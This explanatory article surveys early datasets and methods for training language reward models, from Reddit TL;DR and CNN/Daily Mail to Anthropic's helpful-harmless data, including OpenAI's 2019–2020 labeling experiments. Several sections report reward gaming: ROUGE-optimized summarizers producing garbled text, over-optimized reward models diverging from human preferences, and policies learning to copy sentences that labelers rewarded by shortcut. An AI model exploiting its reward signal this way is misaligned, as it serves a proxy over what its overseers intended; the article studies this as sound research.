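# The first datasets for training language reward models: Reddit TL;DR, CNN/Daily Mail, Stack Exchange votes, Stanford Human Preferences and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

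## What is a reward model, and why did the first ones rely on existing text?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text with a single number. Developers train it on human judgments so that texts people prefer score higher. They then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a second model, which writes text. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF today as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a language model's initial training on web text. The other parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

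Between 2019 and 2023, most of the judgments used to train reward models came from a few datasets: new labels on summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and conversations that the AI company Anthropic paid people to hold with its models.

### From pairs to scores

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Comparisons also suit text better than scores do. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and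 colleagues (2019), who were among the first to train reward models for language, found in early trials that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores.

A reward model for text is normally a language model with a small addition, a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. To tie that number to preferences, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

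P(better one preferred) = σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the model gives the better summary a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. With this gap of 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the better summary is about 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. A gap of 3 in the right direction would reduce the loss to 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on training.

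The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same loss as 2 and 1. Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess Elo ratings, where a difference in points also predicts who wins. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues call the reward model a "preference model" and equate one point of its score with roughly 174 Elo points.

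The formula is sensitive to label noise, meaning labels that differ from what careful judges of the intended quality would give. If the model scores one text 5 points above another and a tired worker clicks the lower-scoring one by mistake, that pair alone adds a loss of about 5, sixteen times the loss in the example above. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any one pair at about 3. A harder problem than random mistakes is that a pair records which response somebody chose but not why. The reason may have been accuracy, length, tone or the ease of checking a copied sentence. The reward model fits whatever features go with being chosen, so in practice the people who supply the labels, and the question they are asked, define what "better" means.

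### Training a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that researchers want to improve. It receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such rounds per policy, far more than they could have paid people to judge. Without a restraint, the policy drifts toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the judges saw. Researchers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The full reward is R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where x is the prompt, y the response, r(x, y) the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability of the response under the policy, π₀(y|x) its probability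 under the model from which training started, and β the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, a summary that has become a thousand times more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.7 points. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the texts the reward model was trained on. When they optimized an early reward model more and more strongly, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the scores were inversely related to the labelers' preferences.

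### Rewards from word overlap

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to text before they began learning rewards for it. They computed the reward with a formula that compares the machine's output with a human-written reference. The standard formula for summaries is ROUGE, which counts how many words and short word sequences the two texts share (ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 pairs of neighboring words). BLEU is its counterpart in translation. Once the references exist, such a reward can be computed immediately, without further human work.

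A summary can score high on ROUGE and still read badly. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one summarizer to imitate reference summaries and another with ROUGE as the reward. Using ROUGE as the reward raised ROUGE-1 on news articles from 38.3 to 41.2, but human evaluators, who rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, scored that system's readability at 4.18, compared with 6.76 for the imitation system. One of its summaries, about a Formula 1 race, ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation system's summary scored 41.6. Combining both kinds of training brought readability to 7.04, so the problem was optimizing ROUGE alone. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly reports that training on ROUGE raised ROUGE but lowered metrics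 based on question answering.

The evidence from translation is milder. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), training on a BLEU-type reward raised the English–French system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, while human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 went from 4.46 to 4.44. The human evaluation covered only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, so raters may have been unable to see it.

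*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) showed that ROUGE is a poor guide to the quality of individual summaries. It ranks whole systems reliably when averaged over many documents, which helps explain why it lasted so long as a benchmark, but a reward must distinguish a good summary of an article from a mediocre summary of the same article. On 2,500 summaries with human ratings, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29, and about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were also rated good by people. Most large corpora also have only one reference summary per document, so a good summary that uses different words scores badly. Stiennon and colleagues add that ROUGE becomes less useful as models improve. It matched their labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from ordinary supervised models, but on only about 50%,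 the rate expected by chance, of pairs from a model trained with human feedback.

### What existing text offered

Asking people instead is slow and expensive. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set of Stiennon and colleagues. Using existing text saved researchers part of that expense.

The first reward models relied on existing text partly because it supplied prompts. An agent in an Atari game creates new situations by playing, but a summarizer needs something to summarize. CNN/Daily Mail, a corpus of news articles with short summaries, has about 287,000 training examples. TL;DR, named after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", has about three million Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote them. For several of their models, Ziegler and colleagues used only the articles and posts from these corpora, not the summaries.

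Researchers could still use the reference summaries to train a starting policy, and could measure success by how often people preferred the machine's summary to the human one. They could also compare a new method with published results. On CNN/Daily Mail, the lead-3 baseline, which copies the first three sentences of the article, has a ROUGE-1 of 40.4, against 41.2 for the best system that Ziegler and colleagues cite. The small gap shows how little a system had to do beyond copying to score well.

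Some existing text already came with human judgments. Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model without collecting new labels, using 2,500 ratings from another group's work on evaluation metrics. The ratings cover five summaries for each of 500 articles, which gives ten pairs per article. Forums hold far more judgments in the form of public votes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such votes because high-quality human interaction data "may be expensive" and small datasets may limit a reward model's performance.

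The first reward models also relied on existing text because the language models of 2019 were so limited that collecting data from conversations with them was hardly practical. That year, Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which produced summaries when someone added "TL;DR:" to the end of a post. Two years later, Askell and colleagues wrote that general-purpose, highly capable systems had not previously been available for this kind of research.

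### Three ways of obtaining the data

Researchers in these years combined text and labels in three ways, which differ in what they had to pay for.

Researchers could use existing text and pay people for the labels. Ziegler and colleagues did this for CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR, and Stiennon and colleagues did it again for TL;DR in 2020, with closer supervision of the labelers. The prompts were existing articles and posts, models wrote most of the candidate summaries, and paid workers chose the best one. The result was a comparison dataset, a collection of pairs that people labeled on request. The researchers chose the question and could correct labelers who misunderstood it.

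Researchers could take labels from existing sites along with the text. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on Reddit, users vote answers and comments up or down. If one answer has a higher score than another to the same question, a researcher can record the two as a preference pair. These labels cost almost nothing and number in the millions, but nobody asked the voters to compare two answers or to apply a criterion the researcher chose. Askell and colleagues trained reward models on vote-derived pairs first, then on smaller sets of human comparisons. Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, consists of pairs derived from Reddit votes and was released as preference data in its own right. *WorldPM* (2025) later found that training on Stack Exchange pairs carried over to general preference benchmarks much better than training on pairs from Reddit or Quora.

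Researchers could also build a dataset without using existing text. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid online workers to chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn, so both the conversations and the labels were new. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

| Dataset | Year | Source of text | Source of label | Number of pairs | Intended quality |
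|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labels on CNN/Daily Mail | 2019 | News articles; summaries by models | Paid labelers | Up to 60,000 choices of the best of four | Accurate summary without redundancy |
| OpenAI's first labels on TL;DR | 2019 | Reddit posts; summaries by models | Paid labelers | Up to 60,000 choices of the best of four | Accurate summary without redundancy |
| OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons | 2020 | Reddit posts; summaries by models and by the posters | Paid labelers | 64,832 | Summary that conveys the post to someone who cannot read it |
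| Anthropic's forum pairs | 2021 | Stack Exchange and Reddit | Votes | About 5.8 million from Stack Exchange alone | Approval by users, as preparation for smaller datasets |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2023 | Reddit posts and comments | Votes | About 385,000 | Helpfulness |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 2022 | New conversations with models | The workers in the conversation | About 118,000 | Helpful and honest replies, as workers understood them |
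| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 2022 | New conversations that try to provoke harm | The workers in the conversation | About 44,000 | Harmlessness; workers marked the more harmful reply |

The datasets' pair counts are not directly comparable, because many pairs can come from the same prompt. Choosing the best of four summaries gives three pairs, since the winner beats each of the others. A forum question with ten answers, all with different scores, gives up to 45 pairs from one set of votes. In Anthropic's data, a typical conversation contains about four comparisons, so roughly 162,000 pairs come from about 40,000 conversations. Pairs that share a prompt carry overlapping information, and Lambert notes that a reward model overfits when researchers shuffle them into the training data as if they were independent.

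## How did news highlights and Reddit TL;DRs become material for reward learning?

CNN/Daily Mail was built to test machine reading comprehension, and the Reddit corpus was built to give summarization researchers something other than news. Both paired documents with short human-written summaries, but neither included judgments of quality. The way their makers obtained those pairs affected the first experiments in learning rewards for language.

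### News highlights

The CNN and Daily Mail websites publish a few bullet points, called highlights, alongside their articles. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) turned these highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions. Researchers at the time had only hundreds of documents with matching questions and answers, too few to train a neural network. Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 CNN articles from April 2007 to April 2015 and 220,000 Daily Mail articles from June 2010 to April 2015. A program hid one name in a highlight, and the system being tested had to find it in the article. One question reads "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The program could hide several names in turn, so the articles produced more than a million questions.

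The program also replaced every name in the articles and questions with an arbitrary marker, such as "ent212". Otherwise a system could have answered some questions without reading the article. For example, if it had seen enough Daily Mail headlines, it could guess that the missing word in one about a bra that helps you "beat breast X" is "cancer".

The summarization corpora then in common use had only one sentence per summary. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues wanted longer summaries, so for *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) they modified the script that Hermann and colleagues had released. Their version put all of an article's highlights back in their original order and treated each as a sentence of one summary, although nobody at CNN or the Daily Mail had written them as continuous text. The resulting corpus reserves 11,487 pairs for testing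 and 13,368 for validation, which leaves 286,817 for training. Training articles average 766 words, and their summaries average 53 words in three or four sentences.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand and judged 25 unanswerable or nearly so. In 8 of these, the software that matches names with the words referring to them had made a serious mistake. The other 17 were ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. Much of this noise comes from hiding and replacing names, so it does not mean that a quarter of the highlights are bad summaries.

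The audit still shows how closely the summaries follow the articles. In 54 of the 100 cases, the question either matched the wording around the answer in the article or paraphrased exactly one of its sentences. Only 2 questions required the reader to combine several sentences. Hermann and colleagues had described the highlights as abstractive, meaning that they do not simply copy the article. That seems right about the wording, but many highlights restate a single sentence, so a system can reproduce much of their content by copying the right sentences.

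### TL;DR lines from Reddit

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" and a one-line summary. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) noted that this habit pairs a text with a summary by the same author, on everyday subjects and in informal language. They started from a public collection of 286 million submissions (posts that start a discussion) and 1.66 billion comments, all posted between 2006 and 2016.

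Völske and colleagues first searched for posts containing "tl" and "dr" with at most three characters between them, ignoring web addresses. They then read examples of the 100 most common spellings and kept the 33 that reliably introduced a summary. Some bots wrote automatic TL;DRs, which would have mixed machine summaries with human ones, so they removed posts by bots, using a list from the Reddit community and checking by hand the accounts with "bot" in their names. Finally, a program split each remaining post at the TL;DR marker, with the document before it and the summary after it. The program discarded posts with more than one marker and posts whose summary was not shorter than the document.

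| Posts remaining | Submissions | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 286,168,475 | 1,659,361,605 |
| After the first search for "tl" and "dr" | 2,081,363 | 3,755,345 |
| After keeping 33 spellings | 2,002,684 | 3,412,371 |
| After removing bots | 1,894,094 | 3,379,287 |
| After splitting into document and summary | 1,667,129 | 2,377,372 |

The corpus contains 4,044,501 pairs of posts and summaries, or about one post in 480. The median submission has 269 words and a 22-word summary, while the median comment has 144 words and a 15-word summary.

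Völske and colleagues checked 1,000 random pairs and found that the program had extracted 95% of them correctly. They were not measuring the quality of the summaries, and some users put a question, a verdict or a joke after "TL;DR". One user described the coffee equipment they planned to take traveling, then used the TL;DR to ask which grinder would fit inside a coffee press. To estimate how many of the lines were summaries, Völske and colleagues counted the pairs in which the document and the summary share a noun phrase. They found 966,430, or 24% of the total, which they call a lower bound because a good summary can use entirely different words. They also found 78,710 summaries phrased as questions and 299,145 containing vulgar language.

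Sources describe the corpus, named Webis-TLDR-17, as having either about 4 million or about 3 million pairs because there are two versions. In *Task Proposal* (2018), Syed, Völske and colleagues announced a summarization contest, the TL;DR Challenge, and cut the original 4,044,501 pairs to 3,084,410 to make their lengths more uniform. Posts in this subset have 100 to 400 words and summaries have 10 to 200. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Dataset for generating TL;DR* (2018) is this smaller version, with an average of 211 words per post and 25 per summary. The organizers later mixed up the names, putting 3 million pairs next to the name Webis-TLDR-17 in their slides on the contest's results. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Reddit Webis-TLDR-17* gives a third figure, 3,848,330 posts, which is about 196,000 fewer than the original count, without explaining the difference. OpenAI made its own,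 much smaller selection in 2020.

### A reward learned from ratings of news summaries

Böhm and colleagues needed no new labels for their reward model because they used ratings from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). Chaganty and colleagues had collected the ratings to measure how much money researchers could save by combining automatic metrics with human evaluation, rather than to train a model. They found savings of only 7–13%. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles at about 15 cents a summary. Each article had four machine summaries and the reference summary. Workers rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale.

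Chaganty and colleagues asked workers only about the quality of the language. They left to future work the question of whether a summary contains the article's important points. The ratings were also noisy. For overall quality, the variance between workers rating the same summary was 0.28, the same as the variance between summaries. Böhm and colleagues averaged the ratings of five workers, which reduces the noise variance to about a fifth of the variance between summaries if the workers' errors are independent.

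Their most successful reward model used BERT, a language model from Google that turns text into lists of numbers. A small neural network converted the numbers for the article and the summary into a score. With only 2,500 rated summaries, Böhm and colleagues left BERT unchanged and trained only the small network. They compared training it to predict the average rating with training it to rank pairs of summaries of the same article, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Ranking worked slightly better. On articles held out from training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.487 for predicting ratings and at most 0.29 for ROUGE. When this reward model picked out a summary as good, people agreed only 56% of the time, compared with about 40% for ROUGE.

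Böhm and colleagues then used the score as a reward for two summarizers. The abstractive summarizer selects sentences and then rewrites them, and the reward affected only the selection. Three readers rated its summaries of 20 articles, which averaged 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75 for the same system trained on its original ROUGE reward. They preferred the new summary for 75% of the articles and the old one for 15%. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The comparison is small but fairly well controlled, because little besides the reward changed.

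The other summarizer is extractive. Five readers scored its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52, ahead of two published systems at 2.27 and 1.66. However, Böhm and colleagues added 0.5 points to the learned reward for each of the article's first three sentences that the system selected, a value they chose after reading summaries produced with different bonuses. The workers had rated language, not content, so the learned reward probably contained little information about which sentences mattered, and the bonus gave the system a rule of thumb for choosing them. The result therefore cannot show how well the system would have selected sentences using the ratings alone.

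### Sixty thousand choices

Ziegler and colleagues, working at OpenAI at the same time, bought new labels instead. They first tested their method without human labelers. They trained a classifier to distinguish positive from negative Amazon product reviews and used its output as a stand-in for human preferences. A small version of GPT-2 continued passages from novels, and the continuation that the classifier rated most positive was always chosen as the best. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, the policy scored almost as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output. The method could therefore recover a known reward from comparisons, although the simulated choices contained no errors or inconsistencies.

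The Amazon classifier was a poor substitute for human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation and trained another policy on 5,000 of their choices. Labelers preferred its output to that of the policy trained on the classifier for 77% of passages. Optimism in a story evidently differs from satisfaction with a purchase, and a small set of labels collected for the task worked better than a large set collected for a different one. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 brought no visible improvement.

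Summarization needed more. Ziegler and colleagues bought up to 60,000 choices for each corpus through Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels. Labelers saw a document with four summaries and chose the best, so they had to read the document only once to judge four texts. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four:

loss = −log [ e^r(best) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)) ]

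Here r(1) to r(4) are the scores of the four summaries and r(best) is the score of the one the labeler chose as best. If all four scores are equal, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen summary has a score of 2 and the others have 1, the probability is 48% and the loss is 0.74. With two summaries, the formula becomes the one for pairs.

An earlier version of the task asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 10. Competent labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the summaries changed during training. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

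Most of the labels came from online collection, meaning that people judged the policy's current output while it was still learning. A reward model trained only on summaries from the original GPT-2 may give unreliable scores to the quite different summaries that a trained policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept sending new summaries to Scale and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. The number of labels required after n of the 2 million training rounds was

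N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N the final total. This schedule collects most labels early: three-quarters of those still outstanding at the start had to arrive by the halfway point. If labelers fell behind, training paused.

Online collection seemed to help with summaries, though not with the continuations of novels. The online policy beat one trained on 60,000 labels of the original model's output for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match the detailed results.) The comparison rests on single training runs, whose results varied a great deal. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 for 79% of posts but lost to the one trained on 30,000 for 60%.

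While the policy was being trained to write positive continuations, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that kind of text, though it remained fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

### Policies that copy

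The policies trained on 60,000 choices learned to copy. On CNN/Daily Mail, 98% of the sentences in their summaries were copied whole from the article, and on TL;DR, 71% were copied whole from the post. GPT-2, unlike several summarizers of the time, has no special mechanism for copying.

Labelers liked the copied summaries very much. Ziegler and colleagues compared systems on 1,024 documents per corpus. Three labelers chose the best summary of each document, and the majority decided. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per system and corpus for accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the document supported every statement in it.

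| Compared with the policy trained on 60,000 choices | The policy's wins, TL;DR | The policy's wins, CNN/Daily Mail | The other system's accurate summaries, TL;DR | The other system's accurate summaries, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on references, then on 60,000 choices | 80% | 74% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
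| The reference summaries | 96% | 84% | Not checked | Not checked |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% | Not checked | Not checked |

The copying policy was accurate in 26 of 30 cases on TL;DR and 29 of 30 on CNN/Daily Mail. These samples are small, but its lead over the other three models is too large to be chance.

The policy nevertheless lost to lead-3, a baseline that simply takes the first three sentences. Lead-3 also beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. On news, it was three points ahead of the copying policy even by ROUGE-1. That success is unsurprising, since journalists usually put the main facts first. Reddit posts have no such convention. Many tell a story from the beginning, and the first three sentences seldom include the ending.

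The policy copied more selectively than lead-3. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the first three words of the article, but the share fell to 1.4% for articles that open with a label and a colon, such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit, it fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that begin with a greeting or a filler word, such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore called their policies "smart copiers". They added that GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any training on human choices, so the policy may have learned from the labels to copy, but not where to copy from.

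### Easy accuracy or a labelers' shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 copied some of the time, and the copied text was usually accurate. Labelers had instructions to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, so they tended to choose the copied ones, and training made copying more frequent. If this explanation is right, the labelers did their job, and copying was a legitimate, if dull, way to meet their criteria.

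The figures partly support this account. When the 2019 models rephrased a text, they often got it wrong, swapping names or joining sentences that did not belong together. Böhm and colleagues found the same weakness in their abstractive system, which attributed a boxer's promise to be on time to his opponent. A careful labeler choosing between a copied sentence and a false one should choose the copy.

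But accuracy alone cannot explain the wins over human-written summaries. If labelers had noticed every inaccuracy, always preferred an accurate summary to an inaccurate one, and otherwise chosen at random, the accuracy rates above imply that the copying policy would have beaten the imitating one on about 80% of Reddit posts and 67% of news articles. It actually won on 97% and 80%. The mismatch is much larger against the reference summaries. Under the same assumptions, about seven in ten news highlights would have to be inaccurate for the copying policy to win on 84% of articles, as it did. On Reddit, even if every author had summarized their own post inaccurately, the policy would have won only about 93% of the time, compared with the actual 96%. The calculation is rough because it rests on 30 summaries per system, but labelers must have been responding to something besides accuracy.

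The other explanation is that labelers were checking for copying. Reading a post and four summaries closely takes time, but a labeler can quickly see whether a sentence also appears in the source. Labelers who used this shortcut would favor any copied text, including lead-3. Ziegler and colleagues believed that some labelers did this, and that they themselves had failed to notice it in time. They described the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what labelers evaluated.

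Ziegler and colleagues' agreement figures offer weak support for the same conclusion. Their main text says that on TL;DR they chose the same summary as Scale's labelers 46% of the time, that two of the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and that chance would give 25%. Their detailed table gives 38% for an author and a labeler, and 46% for two labelers. The main text has the same mismatch for the task with positive continuations, so it probably quotes the wrong row. If the table is right, labelers agreed with one another on TL;DR more often than they agreed with the authors. This suggests that the labelers shared a criterion that the authors did not, since random carelessness would also have lowered the labelers' agreement with one another. On positive continuations, however, an author and a labeler agreed more often (44%) than two labelers did (38%). These figures come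 from only 100 questions per task, with margins of error as large as 5 points. The questions also used summaries from the original GPT-2, so the figures don't show how labelers behaved later, when most of the summaries were copied.

Both explanations probably apply. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, which is enough to explain why a policy starting from GPT-2 would begin to do it. A preference for copying would explain why labelers ranked copied text so far above summaries written by people.

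### Corpora, instructions and quality control

The reference summaries may also really have been worse for the purpose. Labelers were to choose a summary that "makes sense on its own". A TL;DR that is a question or a joke fails this test however good the labeler is, and Völske and colleagues had already found many such lines. Length may also have affected the Reddit results. The policy had to write between 55 and 75 tokens (words and word fragments), or around 50 words. The average TL;DR is about half as long, so it has less room for detail. On news, the lengths were similar and the policy still won on 84% of articles, so length explains at most part of the difference.

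Ziegler and colleagues may have put the news highlights at a disadvantage by cutting each article to its first 500 tokens, about half of an average CNN/Daily Mail article. The highlights cover the whole article, so if labelers read the shortened version, a true highlight about the second half would have looked like invented information, which they had instructions to reject. Summaries from Lead-3 and the copying policy could not have had this problem. In their next paper, OpenAI's researchers looked further into why labelers disliked news highlights.

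Reddit authors' summaries fared very differently in the TL;DR Challenge. *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) reports that crowd workers scored the authors' TL;DRs and the output of five models on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. The authors' TL;DRs tied for first place with one model, but they ranked first alone when workers saw one summary at a time and rated its content and writing separately. The models' summaries contained hardly any words that were not in the post, so staying close to the source did not lead workers to prefer them. One worker complained that a summary "Only copies a few sentences."

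The contest shows that labelers don't always prefer copied text to what Reddit users write about their own posts. It doesn't directly test the shortcut explanation, because the competing models were different and at least three people had checked each test item for quality, which presumably removed many of the questions and jokes. Having to give reasons makes it harder for labelers to hide a quick check for copying, and better references give them less reason to look for an alternative.

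In the 2019 experiments, the same company labeled both corpora under nearly the same instructions, so the difference between 98% copying on news and 71% on Reddit comes largely from the texts. GPT-2 already copied more from news before training, when 10% of its news summaries began with the first three words of the source, compared with 1% of its Reddit summaries. The news instructions also favored copying, because they had an extra rule to mark down quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. The settings for the two corpora differed slightly too, with less random variation in the news summaries, so the texts may not account for all of the difference.

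The starting policy affected copying even more than the corpus did. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reference summaries before training it on human choices, the share of sentences copied whole fell to 30% on news and 6% on Reddit. The KL penalty helps explain this, since it holds a policy near its starting point, so a model that has learned to rephrase is penalized for switching to copying. But training on the references did not make the paraphrases reliable. These policies had the highest ROUGE scores in the study, yet on 74% of news articles and 80% of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policies that copied more.

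The researchers' written instructions told labelers to look for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to treat added information as a fault. The instructions did not mention copying. Labelers also learned from about 100 examples that the researchers had labeled. But a summary made of well-chosen sentences from the source satisfies every written rule. To that extent, the policy did what the researchers had asked for, and even conscientious labelers would probably have rewarded some copying.

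Quality control failed at a later stage. Scale collected questions on which a few trusted labelers agreed and mixed them into its freelancers' work to identify poor labelers. These test questions used summaries from the original GPT-2, so freelancers could not tell them from the real questions at the start of training. As the policy changed, the real summaries began to look different and the test questions became recognizable. The check weakened just as copying spread, and a freelancer could in principle answer the test questions carefully and rush through the rest. Online collection also required fast answers, so by the time Scale identified a bad labeler, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model.

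These experiments cannot show how much less the models would have copied with better supervision, because none of the experiments had it. Even the labels for the offline policies came from the same fast process. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was what limited their results, and they proposed collecting labels in batches in future. They would train the policy against a fixed reward model, stop, have people judge a new set of summaries without time pressure, and repeat. They also suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept each other's criticism as valid.

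## How did OpenAI build its TL;DR comparison dataset, and what did the choice of posts decide?

In OpenAI's next project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed, and supervised the labelers much more closely. They trained only on Reddit posts this time, kept news articles for testing, and released 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries. Their choice of posts affected how long the models' summaries were, what the reward model scored highly, and how good the results look.

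### From three million posts to 123,169

The researchers started from the smaller version of the Reddit corpus, with about 3 million posts. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and all comments, then kept only posts from 29 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that the general public could understand. They dropped posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", which usually continue an earlier story, and posts on certain topics, such as suicide and graphic sex. They also dropped posts of more than 512 tokens so that the rest would fit the models' input. This left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no reference summaries.

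For supervised training, the researchers also filtered the posters' summaries. They removed summaries that contained too much profanity, began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", or were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48 (roughly 18 to 36 words). These rules eliminated 57% of the remaining posts and left 123,169, about 5% of which the researchers held out for validation.

The length rule was meant to remove summaries under 16 tokens, which were usually poor, and to make the references overlap in length with the models' summaries, which tended to be long. The researchers later found that their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average. With a gap of 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring summary 62% of the time. This check is partly circular, because the reward model gives longer summaries higher scores.

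| Subreddit | Training posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| r/relationships | 63,324 | 54.3% |
| r/AskReddit | 15,440 | 13.2% |
| r/relationship_advice | 8,691 | 7.4% |
| r/tifu (embarrassing stories) | 7,685 | 6.6% |
| r/dating_advice | 2,849 | 2.4% |
| r/personalfinance | 2,312 | 2.0% |
| 23 others | 16,421 | 14.1% |

About two-thirds of the posts are about relationships. The allowed subreddits also included ones on books and cooking, but these contributed only 161 and 114 posts.

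### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI reports that about 80 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge worked on the project. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. Before writing the instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, 10–20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a chat room and on video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

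Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone. In one example that Stiennon and colleagues published with the data, the poster's car slid two or three meters in an accident. A model summarized this as "2-3m damage to my car", and the labeler asked in a note whether fast driving had caused the accident. After reading the post, the labeler chose the poster's own summary and marked 8 on a nine-point scale.

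On this scale, 1 means that the first summary is clearly better, 9 means that the second is, and values near 5 mean that the labeler is unsure. The released files call this field "confidence", which makes it easy to misread. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) took 1 to mean very low confidence when they reproduced the project with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their largest reward model predicted the labeler's choice for 80% of pairs marked 1, 59% of those marked 4, 58% of those marked 6 and 77% of those marked 9. They could not explain the high accuracy for pairs marked 1, but it would be expected because the labelers were sure of those choices.

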